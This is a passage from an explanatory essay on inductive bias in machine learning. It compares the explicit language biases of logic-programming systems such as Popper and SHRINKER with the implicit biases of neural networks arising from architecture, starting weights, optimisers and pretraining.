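If the background knowledge contains `mother` and `father` instead of `parent`, they can fill Q and R in only four ways, so the metarule leaves very little to search. Metagol, an ILP system that uses metarules, could cover all grandparents with those four rules. In practice it finds a smaller program by inventing a new relation, `grandparent_1`, which holds for mothers and fathers, and chaining it with itself. The user never wrote this relation, but its definition uses only relations the user supplied.

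Popper, an ILP system that Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, introduced, asks for less. Its *predicate declarations* only list which relations may appear in conclusions and which in conditions:

`head_pred(target,2).`
`body_pred(head,2).`
`body_pred(tail,2).`

The 2 is the number of arguments. These lines reject any rule that has `target` among its conditions, but they allow the nonsensical rule that takes the tail of a letter, because they don't specify types. Users can add types as a separate constraint, and can impose metarules on Popper in the same way.

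Finally, the user sets limits on size. Cropper and Morel give a formula for the largest possible number of programs. Let c be the number of relations allowed in conclusions, b the number allowed in conditions, a the largest number of arguments, v the number of variables allowed in a rule, m the number of conditions allowed in a rule, and n the number of rules allowed in a program. There are k = b × vᵃ possible conditions, because each of the a argument places can hold any of the v variables. Writing C(k, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from k, the number of possible rules is

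R = c × vᵃ × [C(k,1) + C(k,2) + … + C(k,m)],

and the number of programs is C(R,1) + C(R,2) + … + C(R,n).

With the three declarations above, three variables and at most two conditions per rule, k is 2 × 3² = 18 and R is 9 × (18 + 153) = 1,539. That gives 1,185,030 programs of one or two rules. Allowing a fourth variable raises R to 8,448 and the number of programs to about 35.7 million. Many are nonsense or duplicates with renamed variables, but the system still needs a way to avoid testing them.

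### Choosing among the rules that fit

The declarations usually leave more than one solution, so ILP systems also need a way to choose among them. Many look for the smallest program, but they measure size differently. Metagol counts rules, Popper counts *literals* (the individual statements in a rule, including its conclusion), and Progol, an older and influential system, uses description length. Cropper and Dumančić report Pedro Domingos's objection to the usual justification for preferring smaller programs, which is that the simpler of two hypotheses with equal training error will probably do better on new examples. Taken literally, he objects, this claim is "provably and empirically false".

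The search method also affects which program a system returns. Aleph, a popular system derived from Progol, picks one positive example and constructs the most specific rule that explains it within the mode declarations. It then searches the generalisations of that rule, by default trying shorter ones before longer ones. It scores each one, by default as the number of positive examples the rule entails minus the number of negative examples it entails. In the Lego example, "builds Lego for a living" scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the correct rule scores 1 − 0 = 1. Aleph keeps the best rule, sets aside the positive examples it covers, and repeats the process with one of the remaining ones. It does not revise earlier rules, so the program may be larger than necessary.

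The user can often change the scoring. Aleph offers 13 scoring functions, and a system called FastLAS accepts one that the user writes. Another system, Metaopt, selects programs that run quickly. For the task of finding a duplicate element in a list, Metagol returns a two-rule program that compares each element with all the later ones, which takes on the order of n² steps for a list of n elements. From the same input, Metaopt returns a three-rule program that sorts the list and then compares neighbours, which takes on the order of n log n steps.

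### How Popper searches

Popper generates a program that satisfies all the current constraints and tests it on the examples. If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude other programs certain to fail too, and repeats the process. It tries programs in order of size, so the first one that passes is a smallest solution.

Cropper and Morel demonstrate this with the task of finding the last letter of a word. The positive examples are that the last letter of "laura" is a and that the last letter of "penelope" is e. The negative examples are that the last letter of "emma" is m and that the last letter of "james" is e. The background relations include `reverse`, which reverses the order of a list.

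Popper begins with one of the shortest candidates:

`last(A,B) :- head(A,B).`

This rule picks the first letter, so it entails neither positive example. It is too specific. Adding a condition to a rule can only reduce what the rule entails, so every version of this rule with extra conditions also misses both examples. Popper therefore excludes all such *specialisations* without testing them, including

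`last(A,B) :- head(A,B), reverse(A,C), head(C,B).`

Next, Popper tries the rule for the second letter:

`last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).`

This rule gets both positive examples right by accident, since the second letter of "laura" is a and that of "penelope" is e. But it also entails that the last letter of "emma" is m, so it is too general. Adding another rule to a program can only increase what the program entails. Any program that contains this rule will make the same mistake about "emma", whatever other rules it has. Popper excludes all these *generalisations*, again without testing them. The next candidate succeeds:

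`last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B).`

Without the example about "emma", the second-letter rule and the last-letter rule would both fit the data. Both have three literals, so the preference for small programs would not favor either one. Popper uses a general-purpose solver to generate candidates, and it would return whichever rule the solver happened to produce first.

Popper draws a further conclusion from the failure of the first-letter rule, which entailed no positive example at all. If a larger program contains such a rule, deleting the rule leaves a smaller program that covers the same positive examples, so the larger one can't be a smallest solution. This argument fails for *recursive* programs, whose rules use the relation they define. One recursive program for the last letter is:

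`last(Word,X) :- head(Word,X), tail(Word,Rest), empty(Rest).`
`last(Word,X) :- tail(Word,Rest), last(Rest,X).`

The first line handles words of one letter. The second defines the last letter of a longer word as the last letter of its tail. The first line alone entails nothing about "laura" or "penelope", but the program needs it. Popper therefore does not use this kind of exclusion on recursive programs.

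Cropper and Morel prove that Popper returns a smallest solution if the declared space contains any solution. The proof assumes that every program in the space eventually stops running. In practice, Popper cuts off programs that run for too long.

### Removing rules before the search

A user who doesn't know enough to declare a tight language bias gets a large hypothesis space and a slow search. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2026) describes a way to recover some of the missing restrictions automatically. Before Popper starts, a program called SHRINKER uses the background knowledge to look for rules that no optimal program can contain. An optimal program makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples and, among programs that tie, has the fewest literals.

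The paper's illustration uses eight relations about lists and numbers. With at most four literals and four variables per rule, there are at least 3,183,545 possible rules. A program can be any set of these, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 programs. The paper works through nine of the rules. The background knowledge lists the heads, tails and lengths of a few short words, along with facts about small numbers. `succ(A,B)` means B is the next number after A, and `lt(A,B)` means A is less than B.

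| Conditions of the rule | Why SHRINKER can remove it |
|---|---|
| `len(A,B)` | Every list has a length, so the condition excludes nothing. |
| `tail(A,A)` | No list is its own tail. |
| `tail(A,B), tail(B,A)` | No two lists are each other's tails. |
| `head(A,B), head(A,C)` | A list has only one first element, so the second condition repeats the first. |
| `tail(A,B), tail(B,C), tail(A,C)` | Removing one element never gives the same list as removing two. |
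| `tail(A,A), head(A,B), odd(B)` | No list is its own tail. |
| `head(A,B), odd(B), even(B)` | No number is both odd and even. |
| `head(A,B), int(B), odd(B)` | Every odd number is an integer, so `int(B)` adds nothing. |
| `head(A,B), succ(B,C), succ(C,D), lt(B,D)` | A number is always less than the number two places after it. |

SHRINKER removes all nine. Some have conditions that can never hold together, so a program works just as well without those rules. The others contain a redundant condition, so a shorter rule gives the same results. To find such cases, SHRINKER combines relations into small patterns and searches the background knowledge for a counterexample to each. If it finds no number that is both odd and even, for instance, it stops Popper from putting both conditions on the same variable. It does not use the training examples, so one run is enough for every task that shares the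 same background knowledge.

Cropper and colleagues tested this on 419 tasks, including visual puzzles, drug design and learning the rules of games from records of play. SHRINKER had 10 seconds per task and Popper had up to an hour. Learning time fell significantly on 178 tasks, by an average of 20 minutes, and rose on 18, by an average of about a second. In a separate experiment with a 24-hour limit, the time for one game task fell from 6.5 hours to 1 second, and for another from 10 hours to 33 seconds.

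Accuracy on new examples rose significantly on 15 tasks and fell on 24. The increases mostly came from tasks where Popper alone had run out of time. The decreases are more surprising, because the paper proves that SHRINKER never removes an optimal program. The paper attributes most of them to a limit in Popper's code. In the game "tiger vs dogs", Popper alone learned a rule containing the conditions `pos_3(V4)` and `pos_3(V5)`. Only the number 3 satisfies `pos_3`, so V4 and V5 must be equal, and SHRINKER removed the rule as redundant. The proof assumes that a shorter equivalent is available, but that rule uses V4 twice inside a single literal, which Popper does not allow "due to legacy reasons".

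The guarantee also depends on the background knowledge. SHRINKER treats a missing fact as false, so an incomplete set of facts can make a good rule look redundant. Suppose a cook uses it on the oats, and the background knowledge describes only the five tasted bowls. Both hot bowls among them are also bright, so SHRINKER would treat "bright" as adding nothing to "hot" and remove every rule that contains both conditions, including "hot and bright", which fits all five tastings. If the background knowledge had also described bowl 100, which is hot and dull, that counterexample would have kept the rule in the space.

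This does not break the guarantee. On the five bowls, "hot" gives the same answers as "hot and bright" with fewer literals, so a learner that prefers fewer literals would have chosen it anyway. But a cook who prefers the most specific rule loses the rule they wanted. Reusing old constraints can also exclude a correct rule. If the cook later tastes bowl 100 and dislikes it, "hot" no longer fits and "hot and bright" does, but the earlier constraint still forbids "hot and bright". The cook therefore has to run SHRINKER again whenever the background knowledge grows.

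### Too weak or too strong

A language bias can fail by allowing too many rules. If a user of mode declarations sets no recall limits, gives everything the same type and does not mark inputs and outputs, the search quickly becomes intractable. Irrelevant background relations have a similar effect, because each one multiplies the number of possible rules. A larger rule space also requires more examples for the same guarantee of accuracy.

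It can also fail by excluding every good program. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of learning to find the last letter of a word from "machine", "learning" and "algorithm", with the background relations `empty`, `head` and `tail`. These relations are enough to write the two-line recursive program above. But if the user of a metarule-based system does not supply a recursive metarule, such as

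`R(A,B) :- P(A,C), R(C,B).`

the system cannot find any program that works for lists of every length. A user of mode declarations makes the same mistake by not declaring that the target relation may appear among the conditions.

Without recursion, a program needs a separate rule for each word length. The three training words have seven, eight and nine letters, so a program with three long rules could fit them perfectly and still give no answer for a ten-letter word. The user could not tell from the perfect fit that the bias was wrong. If the size limits were too tight for the three long rules, the system would find no solution, and the user would at least know that something was missing.

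Adding a relation can sometimes make up for a missing rule form. Cropper and Morel's version of the task needs no recursion because the user supplies `reverse`. But this requires the user to know what a good solution looks like before the system finds one. Some systems, such as Metagol, reduce this burden by inventing relations. Researchers have also tried to infer mode declarations from data and to identify sets of metarules that suit many tasks.

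In 2020, Cropper and Dumančić considered this trade-off one of the main obstacles to wider use of ILP. They wrote that Metagol is extremely efficient with suitable metarules and "almost useless" without them, and that a single wrong argument type in a mode declaration can prevent a system from finding a good solution. Users often have to adjust their declarations by trial and error. SHRINKER helps when the bias is too weak, but it only removes rules, so it cannot repair a bias that is too strong.

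### How much explicit control this gives

ILP does well on the first test of explicit control, whether the designer can state the bias. Mode declarations, metarules and size limits are short texts that another person can check before training, but they are not always the whole bias. Popper's ban on repeating a variable inside a literal is in its code, not in the user's declarations. The order in which its solver produces programs of equal size is an unwritten preference. Aleph has many parameters that affect what it learns, and Cropper and Dumančić say that even experts have trouble choosing them.

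Logic-based learners enforce restrictions more reliably than preferences, such as a preference for smaller programs. Popper generates only programs that satisfy the declarations, so it cannot return a forbidden rule, whatever the data. It provably returns a smallest solution if it has time to finish, but in the SHRINKER experiments it returned the best program it had found when the one-hour limit ran out. Aleph does not guarantee a smallest program even with unlimited time.

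The user can foresee some effects of the bias but not others. If the cook does not declare `bright` as an allowed condition, no learned rule will mention brightness, even for kinds of bowl that never appeared in training. But if the background knowledge contains the rule `appetising(X) :- bright(X)` and the cook allows `appetising` as a condition, a learned rule can still depend on brightness under another name. The cook therefore has to read the background knowledge along with the declarations. The user will find it harder to predict which of the permitted programs the system will return. The user can check six candidates by hand, as in the Lego example, but with three million possible rules the only practical way to find out is to run the search. The user can then read the result and work out what it implies for new inputs before using it.

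ILP also makes it easy to change one part of the bias. In Popper, a single line is enough to forbid two relations, p and q, from appearing among the conditions of the same program:

`:- body_literal(_,p,2,_), body_literal(_,q,2,_).`

Deleting the line restores the old space and leaves the other declarations unchanged. But as Gordon and desJardins warned, separate biases can interact. In the "tiger vs dogs" game, either of two restrictions would have been harmless alone. Popper's ban on repeated variables still allowed an equivalent longer rule, and SHRINKER's removal of redundant rules would have kept the shorter one. With both in place, Popper could no longer express the rule, and a user who checked each restriction separately would have found nothing wrong.

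## Where a neural network's bias comes from

The designer of a neural network chooses an architecture (the arrangement of units and connections), a way of setting the starting weights, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the training data. The network's bias results from all four, and the designer has no equivalent of a mode declaration for specifying it directly. Much of it is *implicit bias*, a preference that nobody wrote down and that results from how training works.

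*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* describes two findings by Zhang and colleagues that indicate how much of a network's bias is implicit. When they randomly labelled the images in a standard dataset, ordinary networks still learned to reproduce nearly all of the labels. A hypothesis space that can fit random labels excludes very little. When they removed the usual explicit preferences, such as a penalty on large weights, networks trained on the true labels still did well on new images, though slightly worse than before. So neither a tightly restricted hypothesis space nor an explicit preference explains why these networks generalise.

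### Architecture

An architecture can restrict a network by fixing some weights at zero and forcing others to be equal. For example, a layer that takes a strip of five pixels and produces four outputs has 20 weights if every output is connected to every pixel. A *convolutional* layer connects each output to only two neighbouring pixels, which fixes 12 of the weights at zero, and it uses the same pair of weights at every position, which leaves two numbers to learn. If those weights are −1 and 1, each output is the difference between neighbouring pixels. For a strip with brightness 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the layer returns 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the edge between dark and light. If the picture moves one pixel to the right and becomes 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, the output moves with it and becomes 0, 0, 1, 0.

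Engineers call this matching shift *equivariance*. If a later step keeps only the largest of the four outputs, the result is 1 in both cases. This is called *invariance*, meaning that the result does not depend on position at all. A convolutional layer that learns to detect an edge in one place can detect it everywhere, whereas a fully connected layer must be trained on examples of edges in each place.

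*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) lists two other ways to get invariance. A designer can average the network's predictions over shifted copies of the input, or add shifted copies to the training data (*data augmentation*). Augmentation does not change the architecture and relies on training to produce the invariance.

*Attention* is the central operation in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. On its own, it ignores word order. For each word in a sentence, an attention layer scores every word by how well the contents of the two match. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the words' numerical representations. These steps don't use the words' positions, so "dog" gets the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Designers who want word order to matter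 have to put it into the input, usually by adding a code for each word's position. Training then determines how the network uses that code.

Two studies of physical problems found that built-in symmetry still helps when data and computing power are plentiful, even though a large network could then learn the symmetry for itself. One of them, *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), compared transformers with and without built-in symmetry at modeling interactions between rigid bodies. The symmetric ones learned more from the same amount of data. Data augmentation closed this gap if training made enough passes through the data, but the symmetric networks still did better at every computing budget tested.

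Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetries into a network grows with scale when networks learn how atoms interact. In their experiments, the error fell as a power of the amount of computation, and the exponent depended on the architecture. To illustrate with invented exponents, if one network's error is proportional to C^(−0.2) and another's to C^(−0.3), where C is the amount of computation, then a thousandfold increase in computation cuts the first error by a factor of about 4 and the second by a factor of about 8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave a network to discover such symmetries by itself.

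These physical problems have symmetries that are known in advance. Images and text have fewer, and some apparent symmetries are false, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Even a correct symmetry doesn't determine most of how a network generalises. A convolutional network that treats all positions alike can still recognise snowmobiles by the surrounding snow, because both can appear anywhere in the picture.

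### Starting weights and the optimiser

A model with only two weights shows how training chooses among functions that the architecture allows. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has one training example, the input (1, 2) with the label 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. The loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², so its derivatives are

∂L/∂w₁ = 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) and ∂L/∂w₂ = 4(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5).

The derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is always twice the derivative with respect to w₁, so every step of gradient descent changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁. With a step size of 0.05, each step halves the remaining error.

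| | Weights from (0, 0) | Prediction at (1, 2) | Weights from (4, 0) | Prediction at (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | (4, 0) | 4 |
| After 1 step | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | (4.1, 0.2) | 4.5 |
| After 2 steps | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | (4.15, 0.3) | 4.75 |
| In the limit | (1, 2) | 5 | (4.2, 0.4) | 5 |

Both models end with a perfect fit. But on the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 4.2.

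The two runs make different predictions only because they start from different weights. Training always changes w₂ by twice as much as w₁, so 2w₁ − w₂ stays at 0 in the first run and at 8 in the second. For any weights that fit the example, the prediction at (1, 0) equals 1 + 0.4(2w₁ − w₂), where the data determine only the 1 and the starting weights determine the rest. More training steps would not remove the difference, because the example carries no information about 2w₁ − w₂.

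The general result concerns *linear regression*, which fits a weighted sum of features to numerical labels. Suppose there are at least as many features as training examples and some weights fit perfectly. If all weights start at zero and the steps are small enough, gradient descent converges to the perfectly fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares, called the *minimum-norm* solution. In the example, the squares add up to 5 for (1, 2) and to 17.8 for (4.2, 0.4). From any other start, gradient descent converges to the perfect fit nearest to where it began. This preference arises without anyone specifying it, because each step is a combination of the training inputs and so training never moves the weights in any other direction.

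A different optimiser can lead to a different solution. Suppose each step moves every weight by the same amount, and the derivative determines only whether the weight goes up or down. Starting from (0, 0), both weights rise together and, if the steps shrink over time, settle at (5/3, 5/3). This model also fits perfectly, and predicts about 1.67 at (1, 0).

A similar result holds for classification. Networks that classify usually minimise the *cross-entropy* loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. This loss is never zero. Once a single unit classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights raises these probabilities and lowers the loss further, so the weights keep growing and only their proportions converge. Soudry and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) that the proportions approach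 those of the *maximum-margin* solution, whatever the starting weights. This solution consists of the smallest weights for which the unit's total is at least 1 for every positive example and at most −1 for every negative one.

For the oats, we can work this out by hand, treating the constant as one more weight. Bowls 111 and 011 differ only in heat. The first total must be at least 1 and the second at most −1, so the weight on heat must be at least 2. The total for bowl 000 is the constant, which must therefore be at most −1. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 with a constant of −1 meet both limits exactly and also classify the other bowls correctly, so no smaller weights would work. A single unit that trains for long enough therefore ends up with the rule "hot", although its designer never specified a preference for short rules. Convergence is very slow, so a unit whose training stops early may still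 depend on its starting weights. A unit that receives "hight" and "brot" as its features will reach the same weights and accept the hight bowls instead.

Both theorems apply to models that compute a weighted sum. A deep network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next, which changes the implicit bias. We can imitate this in the two-weight model by setting w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and training u₁ and u₂. The model can still represent every perfect fit found so far. But if u₁ and u₂ both start at 0.01, gradient descent with very small steps ends near w = (0.016, 2.49), which fits the training example but predicts 0.016 at (1, 0) instead of 1. The squares of w₁ and w₂ add up to about 6.2, so this isn't the solution with the smallest weights. Only the way the model expresses its weights has changed, since the data, the optimiser and the start near zero are the same as before.

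*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* gives two reasons why theorists still study weighted sums. Some large networks behave approximately like linear models during training, and linear results can suggest what to look for in other networks. But a designer can't determine from either theorem how a particular deep network will treat a new kind of input.

### How random weights favour simple functions

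Another way to study deep networks is to ask which functions they compute before training. Many settings of the weights give the same function. For example, the single unit that accepts exactly the hot bowls would still do so if its weight on heat were 3 instead of 2. If far more settings produce one function than another, a search through the weights may be more likely to find the function with more settings.

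*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measured this for functions with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The ten-layer network was large enough to represent all of them. The researchers drew its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that gave a function f estimates its prior probability, P(f). This prior is a preference bias like the weights P(h) in the earlier bounds, except that it comes from the architecture and the distribution of the network's random weights instead of from a designer's list.

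A function's complexity, K, was the Lempel-Ziv complexity of its 128 outputs, written as a string of zeros and ones in a fixed order. Lempel-Ziv measures are related to file compression and give low scores to strings with repeated patterns. The probability P(f) that the network computes a function f fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The rate of this fall matters because the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, approximately as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two trends cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. If P(f) falls even slightly more slowly, complex functions dominate because there are so many more of them.

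Earlier research had found the same preference for simple functions but could not vary it much, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by drawing their network's random weights from a wider distribution, increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 8. This makes complex functions more common in networks like theirs, where each unit applies tanh, a function that squashes the unit's total into the range from −1 to 1. They estimate that even at 8, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this preference was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions.

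They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fit every training label, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts. When the true function was simple, the network with the weaker preference made many more mistakes. It usually found functions more complex than the true one, while the other network tended to find simpler ones. When the true function was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

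A further test excluded all functions above a complexity limit. Errors were lowest when the limit equaled the true function's complexity. Raising it further steadily increased the random learner's errors but made little difference to the strongly biased network. This supports Wilson's view that a good enough preference among functions makes restricting them largely unnecessary, at least for inputs like those in the experiment.

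Widening the distribution of the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so the comparison alone does not show that P(f) caused the difference. Mingard and colleagues therefore used P(f) to predict, without any gradient descent, how complex the trained networks' functions would be for several targets and training-set sizes. They used an approximation to Bayes' rule, which implies that the probability of a function after training should be proportional to P(f) if the function fits the training data, and zero if it doesn't. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks. Experiments with larger networks on handwritten digits and small photographs showed similar patterns, although the full calculation was impossible for those networks.

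This is good evidence that the map from weights to functions explains much of why networks generalise at all. The optimiser may also add a bias of its own, as Mingard and colleagues acknowledge. They suspect that gradient descent helps networks develop useful internal features, and that biases from the optimiser account for much of the recent progress in large models such as GPT-4. Knowing that networks generally prefer simplicity also does little to help predict which of two fairly simple functions a network will learn. The experimental results can be used to predict roughly how complex the learned function will be, but a user may need to know whether it depends on the snow or on the snowmobile.

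### When a different bias works better

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias by changing the *activation function*, which each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Earlier work had found that ReLU contributes strongly to the preference for simple functions.

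A program designed the activation function using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network from random weights with the function held fixed. The outer loop then adjusted the function, usually by changing the heights of about 50 points along its curve, so that networks trained with it would do better on held-out data. Each round used new starting weights and a new split of the data, so that the function would suit the task instead of one particular run. The measure of complexity was how much a network's output rises and falls along straight lines between training inputs.

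On four standard image-classification tasks, the learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it produced a smooth variant close to one already widely used. But when the task was to predict a number from the same images, such as a digit's value, the learned activations were clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. Ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees on tables of data, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, networks with learned activations did as well as decision trees. The amount of complexity that worked best varied between datasets.

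The contrast was largest on arithmetic tasks. Networks with ReLU sometimes memorise the training examples first and generalise only much later, a delay known as *grokking*. Networks trained on addition with wrap-around converged about ten times faster with learned activation functions. A single activation function trained on 22 arithmetic tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

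In an experiment on controlling inductive bias, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. Either part was enough to predict the label. The ReLU network used only the digit. On test images where the digit was random and only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. They then learned one activation function that favoured the digits and another that favoured the photographs. Networks with these functions relied more on the intended part, even though the training images were still ambiguous.

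However, the outer loop needed held-out images in which only the intended part predicted the label, so someone had to know what the network should rely on and collect examples that separated it from the alternative. Accuracy on the photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative, and with enough training the network went back to relying mainly on the digits. The optimiser and the length of training therefore still affected the result after the architecture had changed.

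### Pretraining as a source of bias

The start at (4, 0) in the two-weight model could come from earlier learning. Suppose the model first trains on the input (1, 0) with the label 4. Gradient descent from (0, 0) changes only w₁ and ends at (4, 0). If the model then trains on the input (1, 2) with the label 5, it ends at (4.2, 0.4), as in the second run. It now predicts 4.2 for (1, 0), close to the old label of 4, even though the second training set doesn't include that example. A model that skips the first stage predicts 1 for that input.

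*Pretraining* is one source of a network's inductive bias. The network first trains on a big general dataset, and its final weights become the starting weights for the next task, as when developers fine-tune a language model. Whatever the network retains from the first task is part of its inductive bias for the second. Goyal and Bengio quote a description of such biases as "training data in disguise". Whoever chooses the pretraining data therefore chooses part of the bias for every later task, through examples rather than rules.

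The bias that training examples produce can sometimes be derived mathematically. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks that train on many sequences, each from a different source, such as a coin with its own chance of landing heads. The network must predict the next item from the earlier ones without being told which source produced them. The best strategy is to weigh the possible sources by Bayes' rule, using their frequencies in training as the prior. A trained network can approximate this strategy on a new sequence without changing its weights.

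For example, if every chance of heads between 0 and 1 was equally common among the training coins, the ideal prediction after three heads in a row is an 80% chance of another. If instead half of the coins were fair and half had two heads, the ideal prediction is about 94%. A designer who controls the mixture of coins can calculate these predictions before training starts. This is much harder for a language model trained on internet text, because nobody has a list of the sources or their frequencies.

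### Distilling a chosen prior

McCoy and Griffiths (2025), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used training data in this way to give a network a bias they had written down. They started from a Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi that learns *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For example, the rule "one or more copies of AB" defines the language AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The model builds such rules from a short list of basic operations, including joining two parts, choosing between parts and repeating a part. Rules that use fewer operations get a higher prior probability, so the prior is an explicit preference for rules that are short when written in terms of these operations.

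To transfer this prior to a network, McCoy and Griffiths repeated the following steps 25,000 times:

1. Draw a language at random from the prior, and draw training strings and test strings from it.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the starting weights of the original network so that a future copy would learn this language better.

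The method produces starting weights from which the network should learn any language in the family quickly. The network was an LSTM, an older type that reads a sequence one item at a time. The method worked less well with transformers.

McCoy and Griffiths tested this approach on 56 formal languages. To reach the same score as the Bayesian model, a network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples, while the prepared network needed about the same number. The prepared network was also faster, taking at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days. They report that ordinary pretraining did not work well in this setting. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths used the same approach in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) to help networks learn concepts from few examples.

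The prepared network could also learn from 8.6 million words that parents had spoken to their children, far more than the Bayesian model could handle. Overall, it did only slightly better than an ordinary network, with a *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) of 19.66 against 19.75. This is as expected, since the bias has little effect when the training set is large and the test sentences are of the same kind. The difference was clearer where the data gave less guidance, as in sentences with several nested phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue".

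McCoy and Griffiths then checked whether the network had received the bias they intended. They repeated the procedure without the operation for repetition, and again without *synchrony*, an operation that lets separate parts of a string match each other. The effects on formal languages were as expected. A network prepared without repetition was much worse at languages that need it. The effects on English were less predictable. Removing synchrony made the network worse at nested phrases, which was not intended. McCoy and Griffiths had expected synchrony to increase *priming*, the tendency to expect a sentence like the one before, but priming stayed about the same without it. They conclude that the method reliably transfers the bias within the family of languages used to prepare the network, but that its effects elsewhere are harder to predict.

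*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes even the first part of this conclusion. A Bayesian prior normally affects learning throughout, because the learner weighs each hypothesis's prior probability against its fit to the data. The prepared network starts from better weights, but afterwards it minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which contains no preference for short rules. In the original experiments with 10 or 100 training strings, training on each language lasted only 6 or 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues extended it to 55 passes, the network fitted the training strings increasingly well, but its predictions on a million test strings got worse. The decline was clearest for languages in which few of the test strings had appeared in training.

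Another objection is that the original study scored the networks on only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. One of the languages consists of some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. A network trained on 1,000 strings from this language, none with more than 16 As, got a perfect score. But it stopped at the right point only for strings with up to 38 As, and stopped too early on longer ones. With 100,000 training strings, the limit was still only 45. The Bayesian model had learned the actual rule, which works for any number of As. An LSTM can represent that rule too, but training did not find it.

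Despite this criticism, the method can still change the network's inductive bias. Under Mitchell's definition, starting weights that affect how a network generalises are part of its bias, as in the two-weight model. The network also handled strings more than twice as long as any it had trained on. But the bias the network received differs from the prior that McCoy and Griffiths wrote down, and the influence of that bias depends on when training stops.

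### Applying the four tests

A designer can state some parts of a network's bias precisely. "Shifting the image shifts the output" and the prior over formal languages are both mathematical statements that another person can check. Translating such statements into weights is difficult. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that it is unclear how to express beliefs about a task as a probability distribution over a network's weights, and proposes learning that distribution from a collection of datasets. For example, a cook who believes that hot bowls are usually tasty can write this as a preferred rule for a logic-based learner, but has no obvious way to write it as the starting weights of a ten-layer network.

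Restrictions built into the architecture are the easiest to enforce. A network that never receives the brightness of a bowl cannot respond to it, unless another input carries the same information. Tied weights are nearly as dependable, apart from the sampling errors that affect convolutional networks in practice. Preferences are much harder to enforce. With enough training, the network that Teney and colleagues had steered towards photographs went back to relying on the digits, and the one that McCoy and Griffiths had prepared began to overfit.

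How much a designer can foresee depends on the size and type of the model. In the two-weight model, a formula gives the prediction at (1, 0) before training. For small deep networks, Mingard and colleagues could predict the likely complexity of the learned function, but not its output on a particular new input. McCoy and Griffiths knew exactly which operation they had removed, but incorrectly predicted the effect of removing it on English.

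That experiment is also the best evidence on whether a designer can change one part of the bias alone. Removing a line from the definition of the prior was easy and left the rest of the definition unchanged. But it also changed how the network handled nested phrases, because training had spread the line's effects across weights that the network also used for other purposes. The other settings are no more selective. Widening the distribution of starting weights weakens the preference for all simple functions, including those the designer still wanted the network to favor.

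## Measuring and changing a network's bias: the planetary-orbit experiments

Nobody writes down most of a neural network's bias, so researchers have to infer it from the network's behaviour or the numbers inside it. They have tried both on the motion of planets, where the right answer is well known. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity, and his law also covers cannonballs and tides. A network that predicts orbits well might rely on Kepler's description, Newton's, or something else that gives the same positions.

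### Refitting a network many times

The no-free-lunch theorem implies that every learner suits some functions better than others. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that the functions a learner picks when it has little data reveal its bias. Their *inductive bias probe* tests a pretrained network against a *world model*, a set of states and a rule that assigns every input to one of them.

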